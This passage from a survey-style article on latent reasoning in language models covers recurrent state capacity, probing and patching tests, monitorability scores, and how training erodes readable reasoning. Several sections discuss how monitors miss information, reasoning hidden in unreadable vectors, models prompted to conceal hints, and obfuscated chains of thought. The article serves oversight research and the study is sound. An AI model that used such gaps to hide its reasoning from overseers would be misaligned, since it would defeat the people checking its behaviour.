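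States in real models are much larger. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares current recurrent designs with states of 262,144 numbers per layer, which for a DeltaNet means 16 tables of 128 by 128. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5, an open model family from Alibaba, are of this kind and the rest use ordinary attention. The version with 9 billion parameters has 12.6 million numbers in its recurrent state, according to *S0 Tuning* (2026). At 16 bits each, they can hold about 200 million bits.

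However large the state is, a long enough text will exceed it. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves this for models made only of Gated DeltaNet layers, which add a fading gate to the rule above. The model reads a table of $n$ random bits, then must answer a question that depends on one entry and on whether the table contains an odd number of ones. It can't predict which entry that will be. The tables produce at least $2^{n-1}$ different sets of answers, and the model needs a different state for each, so the state must hold at least $n-1$ bits. Writing out reasoning after the question doesn't help, because the model would compute that reasoning from the same state.

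In practice, models seem to lose information long before their state is full. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) found that trained states concentrate most of their content in a few directions, and that removing half of the state often made text prediction only modestly worse. This suggests that much of the state is unused, although an average over ordinary text could hide the loss of a rare but important signal.

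### What probes and patches find in recurrent states

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) traced one such loss. They told an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model which person's phone number it would need, then had it read a phone book. The model had to keep only one number, yet it did worse as the phone book got longer. Putting a marker word in front of the right entry more than doubled the model's accuracy on long phone books.

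To see what the state held, they replaced the phone numbers with professions from a list of 20 and trained linear probes to recover the right one. When the entry was marked, the probes did better and succeeded from earlier layers. So the model's main problem was storing the fact, not looking it up later.

They then copied the write gates for only the ten or so tokens of the phone number from a run with the marker into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked version, and the reverse swap lowered it by as much. Turning up these gates by hand gave almost perfect accuracy. Yarden and colleagues explain that a token's representation takes nearly ten layers to reflect that this is the wanted entry, and the gates take several more. By then, the text has already passed through many of the layers that should have stored the number.

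Training can matter as much as size. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, trained very small networks to find four stored pairs among distractors. One network scored 2.1%, about chance, but the same network reached 100% when training gradually increased the distance between the pairs and the question. Training succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with this schedule and in 1 of 10 without it. You can't work out what a state contains from its size and the text that went in, so you have to inspect the state itself.

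The usual tools work on these states, at least for simple questions. In *S0 Tuning*, a probe for task-relevant information on coding problems scored 0.93 on the recurrent state and 0.90 on the ordinary hidden state, where 0.5 is chance. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used activation patching to find which states matter when Mamba recalls a fact, and the pattern resembled that of transformers in several ways. But a probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. Yarden and colleagues' probes could pick out one of 20 professions because the answer was already known to be one of those 20.

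Recurrence also rules out a useful test. In a transformer, researchers can block attention between the answer and one earlier token to see whether the answer depends on that token. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) notes that this is impossible in a Gated DeltaNet layer, because the layer has combined all past tokens into one state. Turning down a token's write gate might be a partial substitute, but it must be done while the model is reading, and it also changes what the layer keeps from earlier tokens.

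In a hybrid model, each token still has its own entry in the attention layers, but an observer can't look only at those layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent layers help determine what the attention layers retrieve, so someone who saw only the retrieved entry would miss why it was retrieved.

### Memories without a text

If a recurrent model writes ordinary text and the software keeps it, anyone with the model can rebuild the state by running the text through it again. This is impossible once the text is gone and only the vectors remain. Some systems compress a long conversation into a few vectors and delete the original. An agent could also store its memories as vectors between tasks. Models could even pass states to each other directly, which *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) explores for hybrid models.

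*Memory Tokens* (2025) adds a new token to a model's vocabulary and tunes that token's embedding until the model can regenerate a chosen text from it. An observer reading a log would see one unfamiliar token where the model receives a whole passage. Kuratov and colleagues packed 7,168 tokens into 16 vectors with a one-billion-parameter model. They estimate by extrapolation that *The Hobbit*, at about 120,000 tokens, would fit into 128 vectors of Llama-3.1-8B.

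A 500-token written summary carries at most 8,500 bits, and a person can read all of it, whereas sixteen vectors of 2,048 numbers have room for 524,288 bits but contain no readable text. In Sheffield and colleagues' analysis, an agent that stores its summaries and memories as text has the same opaque depth as a single forward pass, while each vector memory that builds on an earlier one makes the unread chain longer.

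Developers could keep the original text alongside the vectors, which would take little extra space. An overseer would then know what went into a memory, but not what information the vectors preserved. A memory made from continuous thoughts would have no original text to keep.

### The limit on a side reader

Suppose a state contains $K$ bits, with every combination of zeros and ones equally likely beforehand, and a side reader gives a short report on it. If the report carries $B$ bits, someone who has read it still lacks at least $K - B$ bits.

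Now let that person guess all $K$ bits, and let $P$ be the probability that the guess contains a mistake. Telling them whether they were right takes at most one more bit. If they were right, they lack nothing further. If they were wrong, they lack at most $K$ bits. On average they therefore lack at most $1 + PK$ bits, and so

$$K - B \le 1 + PK \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P \ge 1 - \frac{B+1}{K}$$

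This is a simple form of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If the report is one token of 17 bits and the state contains 100 bits, the reader will get something wrong at least 82% of the time.

The failure rate can be much higher than 82%, because the formula limits only the average amount of information. A tool that printed all 100 bits about one time in six, and nothing otherwise, would fail almost as rarely as the formula allows. If every report has to fit into 17 bits, there are only $2^{17}$ possible reports, and so at most $2^{17}$ different guesses for $2^{100}$ possible states. The chance of getting everything right is then at most $2^{-83}$, which is practically zero.

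Getting most of the bits right is easier than getting all of them right. A report that listed 17 of the state's 100 bits would leave the reader to guess the other 83, and about 41 of those guesses would be wrong. A better code could use the 17 bits to describe the whole state approximately, but even the best code would get about 26 of the 100 bits wrong on average.

Longer reports can carry more information. Anthropic's verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each state, which could carry 8,500 bits if every token were equally likely, but English is far more predictable than that. At roughly 3 bits per token, the rate measured for Llama-3.1-8B on books, 500 tokens carry about 1,550 bits, or a third of what Kuratov and colleagues recovered from one vector. This is a rough comparison between different models, but it suggests that even a long description would have to leave a lot out if a state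 were densely packed.

A tool can still answer one well-chosen question. The answer to "Does the model think this is a test?" takes only one bit, and an activation oracle can supply it, but someone has to think of the question first.

A true bottleneck avoids the limit because it discards everything the reader doesn't see. If the system keeps 17 of the 100 bits, the reader can't reconstruct the other 83, but those bits can't affect the answer because no later step receives them. Leakage is still possible, because the next step may use a signal that the reader receives but doesn't recognise.

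### Present, recoverable and usable

The bit counts so far follow Claude Shannon's theory of information, which ignores how hard it is to get the information out. In Shannon's sense, most encrypted messages still contain the original, since someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu and colleagues (2020) propose a measure that depends on the reader. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains, one first fixes the set of prediction methods that the reader can use and then compares two figures:

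$$\text{usable information} = U_{\text{without}} - U_{\text{with}}$$

$U_{\text{without}}$ is the lowest average uncertainty about a fact that any of these methods can reach without access to the state, and $U_{\text{with}}$ is the lowest that any can reach with access to it. If the set includes every possible method, the measure becomes Shannon's.

Suppose a state contains two numbers. The first is 1 if the user asked for an honest answer and 0 if they asked for a flattering one. The second is 1 if the model plans an honest answer and 0 if it plans a flattering one. All four combinations are equally common, and an overseer wants to know whether the plan matches the request. A linear probe estimates the probability of a match from a weighted sum of the two numbers. No choice of weights gives better estimates than always answering 50%, so the usable information is 0 bits. A small neural network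 can compare the two numbers and get the full 1 bit.

The distinction is especially important for latent reasoning. In the pen problem, the question already determines both 12 and 8, so someone who has the question gains no Shannon information from a hidden state that contains them. But later steps can use those numbers without computing them again. Similarly, a translator can't add Shannon information about a state, but its text may be far easier for a person to use than the state itself.

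How much text can be recovered from a compressed state depends on how powerful the reader is. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers, trained it briefly to repair the damage, and measured how much text it could recover from one vector. It recovered 97 tokens with one layer and 400 with four, compared with 1,438 for the full 32-layer model. An overseer whose tools are simpler than the model's own later layers may therefore miss information that those layers use easily. If a linear probe fails to find a fact, for example, the fact may still be present in the vector.

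Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that an ordinary transformer is almost certainly injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce the same final hidden state. For any two prompts, the distance between their states is a very smooth function of the model's weights, and such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states, and they show that random starting weights and gradient descent almost surely avoid the thin set. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

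The proof treats hidden states as exact real numbers. If each number is rounded to 16 bits, a vector of 4,096 numbers can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values, but there are $2^{65{,}552}$ possible prompts of 3,856 tokens, so some prompts must share a state. This doesn't contradict the tests, because almost all of those prompts are gibberish, but it means rounded states can't be "lossless" for every possible prompt.

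The theorem alone is also not enough to recover the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm needs the hidden states at every position. It tries tokens for the first position until one reproduces the first state, then repeats this for each later position. They say recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise describes the difficulty as computational, since only one correct answer exists.

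An overseer usually already has the prompt. Running the algorithm on the pen problem would return the sentence about Ana and her four pens, but it wouldn't show whether the model had worked out the 12 yet, made a mistake, or suspected it was being tested.

### Many features in one vector

A whole thought compressed into a single vector can still be hard to read, because models can store many more features in a vector than it has numbers. They do this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition.

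In two dimensions, three features can point 120 degrees apart, with A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). A feature counts as present if the dot product of the state and the feature's direction is positive. If only A is present, the results for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the check works. It also works when A and B are both present, which makes the state (0.5, 0.87). If all three are present, they cancel to (0, 0), the same state as when none is present. Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at once.

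Reading the state correctly also requires a complete list of the features the model uses. Suppose the model uses a fourth feature, D, in the direction (0.5, 0.87). A state containing only D is identical to one containing A and B, so a reader whose list omits D will confidently misreport it as A and B.

Random directions overlap less in vectors with more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. If a state contains 100 features of equal strength, the others disturb the reading of any one by about $\sqrt{100}/64 \approx 0.16$, compared with a signal of 1. With a cutoff at 0.5, a check for one particular feature is wrong less than one time in a thousand.

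That accuracy makes it easy to check a vector for one feature, but listing all its features is still hard. If the model has a million possible features, about 700 absent ones will pass the cutoff by chance, along with the 100 that are present. A method that estimates all the features together could do much better, but it would need an accurate list of the million directions.

Even a full and correct description of a state would cover only one moment. A perfect reader might show 12 after one step of the pen problem and 8 after the next. The model may have subtracted 12 from the £20 that Ana paid, or it may have mistakenly subtracted the 4 pens from the 12, which also gives 8. Both procedures produce the same two snapshots, which is why variable transparency doesn't guarantee algorithmic transparency. Changing the payment to £50 would distinguish them, since the first procedure would give 38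 and the second would still give 8. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's forward chaining relies on changes of this kind, and it had to choose among only four operations on a handful of numbers. With 100 features in each state, far more procedures would fit any one pair of snapshots.

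## How can one tell that the readable state is the one the model uses?

A tool can read a number correctly from a hidden state even if the model gets its answer some other way. To find out whether the model uses the state, researchers change the state, keep the question the same, and see what happens to the answer.

### Five tests, from crude to precise

Suppose a latent reasoning model is working out Ana's change, and a tool reads "12" in the state between the multiplication and the subtraction. One would test that state in this order:

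1. Delete it. If the model still answers £8, it didn't need the state, and a reading of the state explains little about the answer. If the model fails, it needed something in that position, which may or may not be the 12.
2. Replace it with random numbers of the same overall size. If the model still succeeds, it only needed the position filled. If it fails, the values matter, though perhaps only because random ones look like nothing the model met in training.
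3. Replace it with a constant, meaning the same state for every problem. If accuracy holds, the state isn't supplying anything specific to Ana's problem that the model needs.
4. Swap in the state from another problem. This is a fairer test, because the replacement is a state that the model really produces. If the answers change, the model uses something specific to the problem, but the test doesn't show what.
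5. Patch in a state with a known different value. If the new state reads "15", the answer should become 20 − 15 = £5.

Only the last test checks the reading itself. Many kinds of damage could make the model answer wrongly, but an answer of exactly £5 is hard to explain unless the model used the readable number in the subtraction.

### States that are needed but empty, and states that are full but unused

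Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026, *CALR*) ran the first four tests on two models that learn from pictures of written solutions. Render-of-Thought (RoT) produces 32 continuous vectors, trained to resemble the visual features of such a picture. Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR) produces codes from a fixed codebook; the researchers tested the version without reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the same 300 grade-school word problems, and also includes CALR, the system they built in response.

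| What the answer step receives | RoT | DLR | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own states | 43.0 | 53.0 | 64.3 |
| No states | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.8 |
| Random states | 1.0 | 52.0 | 1.7 |
| The same states for every problem | 43.0 | 53.0 | 1.1 |
| Another problem's states | 42.0 | 53.0 | 1.4 |
| Its own states, but no question | 2.0 | 1.0 | 61.9 |

Another problem's vectors work just as well in RoT as the right ones, and they leave 98% of individual answers unchanged. The vectors therefore seem to act as a switch that puts the model into the mode in which it learned to answer. Deletion alone would suggest that RoT does all its reasoning in the vectors, since it scores 1% without them. But that score shows how RoT does without an input it always had in training, rather than how well a model does without latent reasoning. A model trained to answer directly, with no vectors, scored 26.2% on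 the full test set.

DLR fails in the opposite way. Wei, Jiang and colleagues used a text-recognition model to decode the codes, and the decoded text contained 53% of the arithmetic steps in the problem's own solution, compared with 13% of the steps in another problem's. The same decoder recovered 1% of the steps from RoT's vectors. DLR's codes therefore contain problem-specific reasoning, but the answer step does almost as well without them. This makes DLR more misleading than RoT for an overseer, who can read a sensible calculation in the codes even though the answer hardly depends on it. It also makes it more likely that in the lemon-tree problem, where DLR answered correctly but its decoded reasoning didn't lead to that answer, the model wasn't using the codes, and that the mismatch wasn't just a decoding error.

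With its codes deleted, DLR still scores about twice as high as the model trained to answer directly. Learning to write the codes apparently taught it something it applies while reading the question, much as staged training helped Coconut on logic puzzles. However, the test used a reproduction of DLR with its codes pooled into six, and this setup's 53% is well above the 44% that the reproduction scored elsewhere in the same paper. The finding also may not hold after reinforcement learning, which might teach the model to use its codes.

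### When deleting a state misleads

LatentChem, a chemistry model with 8 billion parameters, produces ten latent vectors before it describes or modifies a molecule. In *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, Lu, Li and Bian (2026) blocked access to these vectors, and the score for descriptions fell from 0.156 to 0.061. When they swapped in another molecule's vectors instead, the score fell by only 0.002.

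Much of the fall in score comes from where LatentChem writes its words, because the score counts only those in the answer. With its vectors, the model nearly always goes straight to the answer and writes about 123 words there. Without them, it writes numbered steps first and then a 17-word answer, though the total length hardly changes (129 words against 125). Another language model judged the complete responses and found no clear difference in chemical correctness.

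For each task, Lu and colleagues then averaged the vectors from a separate set of molecules and used the resulting sequence for every input. The model kept at least 96.7% of its score on each of the seven tasks. They conclude that the vectors work as a soft prompt, a set of vectors that steers the model in the same way whatever the question. Yet simple probes can read some information from the vectors, such as an estimate of how many rings a molecule has. On the description task, about 96% of the variation in the vectors follows a path that all molecules share. The probes read the small remainder, which the model hardly needs because the molecule is still in its input.

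The molecule's own vectors could still have affected the description after the swap, because LatentChem also uses them to update a separate representation of the molecule, and the swap left the updated version in place. To test this, Lu and colleagues combined the fixed sequence with the original representation. The description score was 0.153, compared with 0.148 for the molecule's own vectors under the same conditions.

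*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* reaches the opposite conclusion about SWITCH, a hybrid model that alternates between text and latent reasoning. On problems that SWITCH had answered correctly after using latent steps, replacing the latent states with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping the latent steps cut it to 81.0%, and replacing the states with random vectors of the same size cut it to 90.5%. The paper takes this as evidence that the latent step performs important, problem-specific computation.

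The numbers don't support this very well. Zeros did far more damage than skipping the latent step, which suggests that the zeros disrupted the model. And if random vectors preserve nine answers in ten, few answers can depend on problem-specific content. The percentages could also come from as few as 21 problems, in which case skipping and randomising differ by two answers. Swapping in states from other problems would test the claim more directly.

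### Hiding the question during training

Wei, Jiang and colleagues attribute the failures of RoT and DLR to how both are trained. The answer step always has access to the question, so it can learn to answer from the question alone. Extra training on the states can make them encode good reasoning, but nothing forces the answer step to use it.

CALR's remedy is to train the states with a reader that never sees the question. The researchers first compress pictures of written solutions into 32 vectors each, and train the reader to produce both the answer and the solution from these vectors. They then freeze the reader and train the model to generate its own vectors from the question. In simplified form, the loss is

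$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_R(y \mid z)\;-\;\eta \log p_R(c \mid z)\;-\;\lambda \log p_D(c \mid z), \qquad z = G(x)$$

where $G$ turns the question $x$ into vectors $z$, $R$ is the frozen reader, $D$ is a frozen text-recognition decoder, $y$ is the answer and $c$ is the written solution. The question enters only through $z$, so a reader that ignored the vectors could do no better than guess. In the final version, the model's own answer step sees the question again, but training hides it some of the time.

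The remedy worked on both counts. Substituting another problem's vectors now reduces accuracy to 1.4%, even when the model can see the right question, while hiding the question lowers it by only 2.4 points. The decoder recovers 74% of the steps in the problem's own solution and 7% of those in another problem's. Accuracy on the full test was 63.8%, higher than RoT (37.8%) and DLR (48.0%) but well below written steps (81.2%).

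These results don't rule out a subtler failure. The model could work out the answer while reading the question, then store it in the vectors beside a correct derivation. The answer step would depend on the vectors, but it would use only the stored answer and not the derivation.

The patching test checks whether the model uses the readable state. CALR generates its vectors in four blocks of eight, each depending on the earlier blocks. Wei, Jiang and colleagues replaced the second block with one from a problem that had the same final answer but a different intermediate value, then had the model generate the last two blocks again. Suppose Ben has £23 and buys five pens at £3 each. His change is 23 − 15 = £8, the same as Ana's, but his intermediate value is 15 and hers is 12. If Ana's calculation continues from Ben's 15, it gives 20 − 15 = £5. Neither problem has that answer, so the model can't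 have copied it from either.

The model gave the expected new answer in 75% of cases in one set of 120 problems and 80% in another. As a control, the researchers swapped in blocks from problems with the same intermediate value but a different final answer. The model still gave the right answer in 87.5% and 82.5% of cases, as often as when they replaced the block with itself. So when the model could solve the problem, its answer nearly always reflected the patched value. This is much stronger evidence than similar patches gave for CODI, where the expected answer appeared only some of the time.

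Patching the block only in the copy that the answer step reads produced the expected answer in 0.8% of cases. The model therefore uses the intermediate value while generating the later vectors, and the answer step takes the result from those. A monitor that looked only at what the answer step relies on would miss this earlier use. As with SIM-CoT, the vectors could also hold more than the decoder recovers, because the loss doesn't penalise extra content.

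### Patterns that appear without the mechanism

Aswal and colleagues used causal tests to check two popular interpretations of latent reasoning. One is that Coconut searches several branches of a logic puzzle at once, and the other is that CODI uses its continuous thoughts as a scratchpad for intermediate results.

The evidence for a search is that the probability of the correct candidates rises from one thought to the next. It also rises in the control model without fed-back states, so the feedback can't be causing the rise. The pattern reverses in a variant that keeps the feedback but mixes up the training stages, so the rise seems to come from the training schedule.

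Removing the thoughts had almost no effect on these puzzles, but a model might use its thoughts when they are present and fall back on another route when they are gone. Aswal and colleagues checked this with causal tracing. They ran the model on a question with a different answer, restored hidden states from the original run at chosen positions, and measured how much of the original output came back:

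$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restored}}}{D_{\text{changed}}}$$

Each $D$ measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those of the original run (as Kullback–Leibler divergence). $D_{\text{changed}}$ is the distance with the different question alone, and $D_{\text{restored}}$ is the distance after restoration. A recovery of 1 means the original output returned in full. On the logic puzzles, restoring the question's positions brought back much of the original output, but restoring the thoughts brought back none.

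The scratchpad interpretation has better support. The readable pattern is again poor evidence, since it is stronger in the control than in CODI. In every model, the match between each thought and the corresponding written step fades quickly after the early steps, so the supposed order is also mostly absent. But on arithmetic, removing the thoughts cut CODI's accuracy from 41.8% to 25.6%, and restoring all of them together recovered more of the original output than restoring any other positions. CODI may well use its thoughts as a scratchpad, but vocabulary projection alone can't establish this. Thoughts can even reduce accuracy, since the variant with mixed-up stages improved from 30.8% to 39.1% without them.

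Aswal and colleagues argue that use is a matter of degree. They found the few directions in each thought to which the model's loss is most sensitive. Deleting these directions did not hurt performance on the logic puzzles, but amplifying them by up to 100 times changed many more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random directions did. Amplification that large pushes the state far outside its normal range, so the result shows what later layers could respond to rather than what they respond to in practice. Still, it suggests that further training could lead the model to use a channel it does not currently use.

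Measuring only accuracy can also miss a weak influence. When Chang, Bai and colleagues moved whole latent sequences between problems, few answers changed, but the probabilities shifted towards the answer to the original problem more consistently than when they moved text. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, pushed Coconut's latent states in chosen directions and found that the model barely responded, though it did respond when they did the same to written steps. They describe the latent states as placeholders.

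### Scoring what a monitor can infer

An overseer doesn't always need to see the whole mechanism. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its written reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict facts of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint.

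*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the usual score, g-mean², as the true positive rate times the true negative rate. Suppose a model relied on a hint in 20 of 100 responses. A monitor flags 15 of those 20, for a true positive rate of 0.75. It also wrongly flags 8 of the other 80, for a true negative rate of 0.9. The score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. A monitor that never flags anything would be right 80% of the time here, but its score is 0 × 1 = 0. One that flags everything also scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores about 0.25.

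In practice, nobody knows which responses relied on the hint. Suppose a model answers B in 20 of 100 runs without a hint, and in 60 of 100 runs when the prompt suggests B. The hint accounts for about 40 of the 60, or two thirds, so a good monitor should flag at least two thirds of them. If it flags only 30, or half, its true positive rate is scored as 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives the full version, which computes true negative rates separately with and without the hint, so that a monitor can't score well just by flagging nothing when there is no hint.

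*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that this estimate is only an upper limit on the share of answers actually caused by the hint that the monitor catches. All 30 flags might be on the 40 answers that the hint caused, in which case the monitor caught 75% of them. But 20 of the flags might be on answers that would have been B anyway, in which case it caught only 10 of the 40, or 25%. More runs wouldn't settle which is true.

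Chance also distorts the score. A hint with no real effect on a question will still appear to have a positive effect about half the time. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs on each question to decide whether the effect is real, and compute the score from the rest. When they did this for a test of deliberate underperformance, an apparent drop in monitorability late in training turned out to be noise.

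*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* reports only the true positive part of g-mean², so its figures aren't comparable with full g-mean² scores. A monitor that flagged everything would score 100% on this measure. When the prompt told the smaller Ouro model to conceal a hint, raising the number of loops from four to eight lowered its score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. Five of the eight tasks showed no such decline, and looped models weren't systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

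### Does it matter whether the reasoning is written?

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared written and latent reasoning in four versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2: one that answers at once, one that writes its steps, CODI, and SIM-CoT, which trains each latent step with a decoder. A sentence in the prompt suggested an answer, and the monitor had to tell whether this hint had changed the model's answer. The researchers determined whether it had by also running each question without the hint, and they did not show the monitor those runs.

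The hint was always the correct answer. A wrong hint would have made the task too easy, because a model seldom reaches the same wrong answer by itself, so a match would reveal that it had used the hint. Not all the models followed hints at first, so Ferreira and colleagues trained them to, and mostly preserved their accuracy without hints.

They measured each monitor by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random response that relied on the hint above a random one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Unlike g-mean², AUROC doesn't depend on the monitor's threshold for raising a flag. The table gives average scores on familiar kinds of question, calculated from the paper's reported scores on new datasets and its reported changes. "Text" is a language model trained to judge the visible output, "projection" is one trained to judge latent states turned into words by vocabulary projection, and "probe"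 is a classifier that reads the hidden states at the answer.

| Model | Maths: text | Maths: projection | Maths: probe | Commonsense: text | Commonsense: projection | Commonsense: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.87 | – | 0.91 | 0.71 | – | 0.94 |
| Written steps | 0.92 | – | 0.91 | 0.68 | – | 0.81 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

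Written steps helped the text monitor in maths but not on commonsense questions. In maths, when a model relied on the hint, its final answer conflicted with the last step it had written 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it hadn't. Commonsense reasoning is looser, so a model can write plausible support for whatever answer the hint suggests, and the mismatch rates there were only 26% and 7%. When Ferreira and colleagues paired the hint-driven answers with reasoning from other, randomly chosen questions to create mismatches, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

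Access to the model's internals restored most of the monitoring ability lost to latent reasoning. In maths, projecting the latent states into words brought the monitor close to its score on written steps, and the probe did about equally well on all four models. But the probe uses the states at the answer, where evidence of a changed answer accumulates. It works just as well on a model with no reasoning steps, so its success doesn't show that anyone can follow the latent reasoning.

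The comparison also tests a built-in checkpoint, SIM-CoT's decoder, against simple projection on the same model. Training each latent step to be translatable did not make this model easier to monitor. In maths, a monitor scored about 0.83 when it read the decoder's output and 0.89 when it used simple projection. On commonsense questions, the decoder had collapsed into variations on "People ..." for every latent step.

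Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the level of internal access matter more than whether the reasoning is written. That fits their results, though the written steps in maths were bare equations, and the models were small and had been deliberately trained to follow hints. Written reasoning also had an advantage when the probe was tested on a different set of commonsense questions. The probe's score fell only from 0.81 to 0.76 for the model that writes its steps, but from 0.91 to 0.74 for CODI and from 0.78 to 0.53, which is close to guessing, for SIM-CoT. Probes also need labelled examples of the behaviour they are meant to catch, whereas in maths an ordinary language model with no such training scored 0.88 just by reading the written steps.

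## Does a readable checkpoint stay readable as training continues and models improve?

Swapping and patching states shows how a model uses them at the time of the test. Each later round of training can change what a readable state means or how much the answer depends on it. It can also make a linear probe or SIM-CoT's decoder inaccurate, because these tools were fitted to the earlier model's states. Their output may still look plausible when it is wrong.

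### What pulls a readable state away from its meaning

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer. Suppose a model solving the pen problem writes "3 × 4 = £12, so £8" in one run and "12 pens, so £8" in another. Both runs earn the full reward, so training makes both kinds of text more likely, although the second is false. Heavy training of this kind can make a model less likely to use words in their ordinary senses. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* notes that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, and that it is unclear how much this hinders monitoring.

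Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that rewarding safe-looking answers can produce safe-looking reasoning. First, the same network writes both, so learning to write safe-looking answers may also lead it to write safe-looking reasoning. Second, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. Using a separate network for the reasoning would prevent the first effect but not the second.

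*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that reasoning can become harder to monitor when the reward fails to capture what developers want. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* argues that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can improve monitorability without anyone aiming for it. A checkpoint's design can't remove either effect, because developers will always train for good answers.

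Gradients can distort a readable variable more directly, and here the design matters. If a later step's errors flow back through a decimal score, training can find the small change to the score that would help that step, which is how a "sports" score could come to encode a footballer's gender. Sampling a word blocks this route, since training can make the word "12" more or less likely but can't turn it into 12.01. A codebook trained with the straight-through estimator has less protection, because the estimator still passes corrections back from later steps and the codebook's entries can change. Designers can freeze the codebook and its decoder, as Wei, Jiang and colleagues froze the reader and decoder in CALR, but both would have to stay frozen in every later round of training.

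Developers also have a reason to shorten the reasoning, since every token costs money. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested the effect by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a penalty on length. After 200 steps, its average reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 71 sentences to 24. Another language model rated each chain from 0 to 4 for how much of the necessary reasoning it contained and how legible it was. The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond and from 3.87 to 3.63 on the AIME. That is a small loss for such a large cut, though a capable rater may not notice a missing step that it can easily fill in.

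A narrow channel has a similar effect even without a penalty on length. Ordinary English is easy to follow because it is redundant, so a reader can guess an unclear word from its neighbours. If the reasoning has to fit into a few dozen symbols and only right answers earn a reward, the model does better by removing this redundancy, for example by giving one symbol different meanings in different places. Allowing more symbols reduces the pressure to do this but lets more information pass unread. No finite limit removes the pressure, because any finite channel is too small for a hard enough problem.

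### Following models through their training

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) saved copies of latent reasoning models throughout training (the "checkpoints" of the title) and tested each one. They mainly used ProsQA, the logic puzzles on which Coconut scores well but seems not to need its continuous thoughts. For example, a model might be told that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a lorpus and every lorpus is a gwompus, then asked whether Tom is a gwompus or a brimpus.

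Jin and colleagues changed one sentence in each puzzle, here to "every lorpus is a brimpus", so that the other candidate became correct. A search program confirmed the new answer for 405 of the 500 test puzzles. In the other 95, the original answer could be reached by more than one route, so no single change would reverse it. Their main measure is counterfactual responsiveness:

$$\text{CFR} = \frac{\text{puzzles solved both before and after the edit}}{\text{puzzles solved before the edit}}$$

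A model that follows the chain of categories should change its answer, while one that relies on some other cue may not. The table gives both rates, in per cent, for Coconut on GPT-2. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Epoch | Written steps replaced | Accuracy on the original puzzles | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 53.8 | 79 |
| 10 | 1 | 67.9 | 72 |
| 15 | 2 | 79.5 | 68 |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7 | 38 |
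| 20 | 3 | 90.6 | 28 |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5 | 17 |

Accuracy rose while CFR fell, with its largest drop when training removed the third written step. The shortest puzzles take three steps, so they had no written steps left, and CFR fell most for them. When Jin and colleagues delayed this stage by six epochs, the drop also came six epochs later, which suggests that removing the step caused it, not longer training. Two runs with other random seeds showed similar drops. For comparison, a model that writes out all its steps had a CFR of 72.5%, and one that answers directly had 0.3%.

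CODI showed little responsiveness to begin with. Its CFR was zero after the first epoch, stayed below 1% through epoch 18, and was only 3.8% in the copy with the best validation score. Coconut and CODI differed in the same way on the one-billion-parameter Llama.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether Coconut failed whenever a puzzle was edited. On 345 of the puzzles, they made a different edit that left the right answer unchanged. At epoch 48, the model solved 97% of these but only 21% of those where the edit changed the answer. They acknowledge that a model ignoring the edits would produce the same result.

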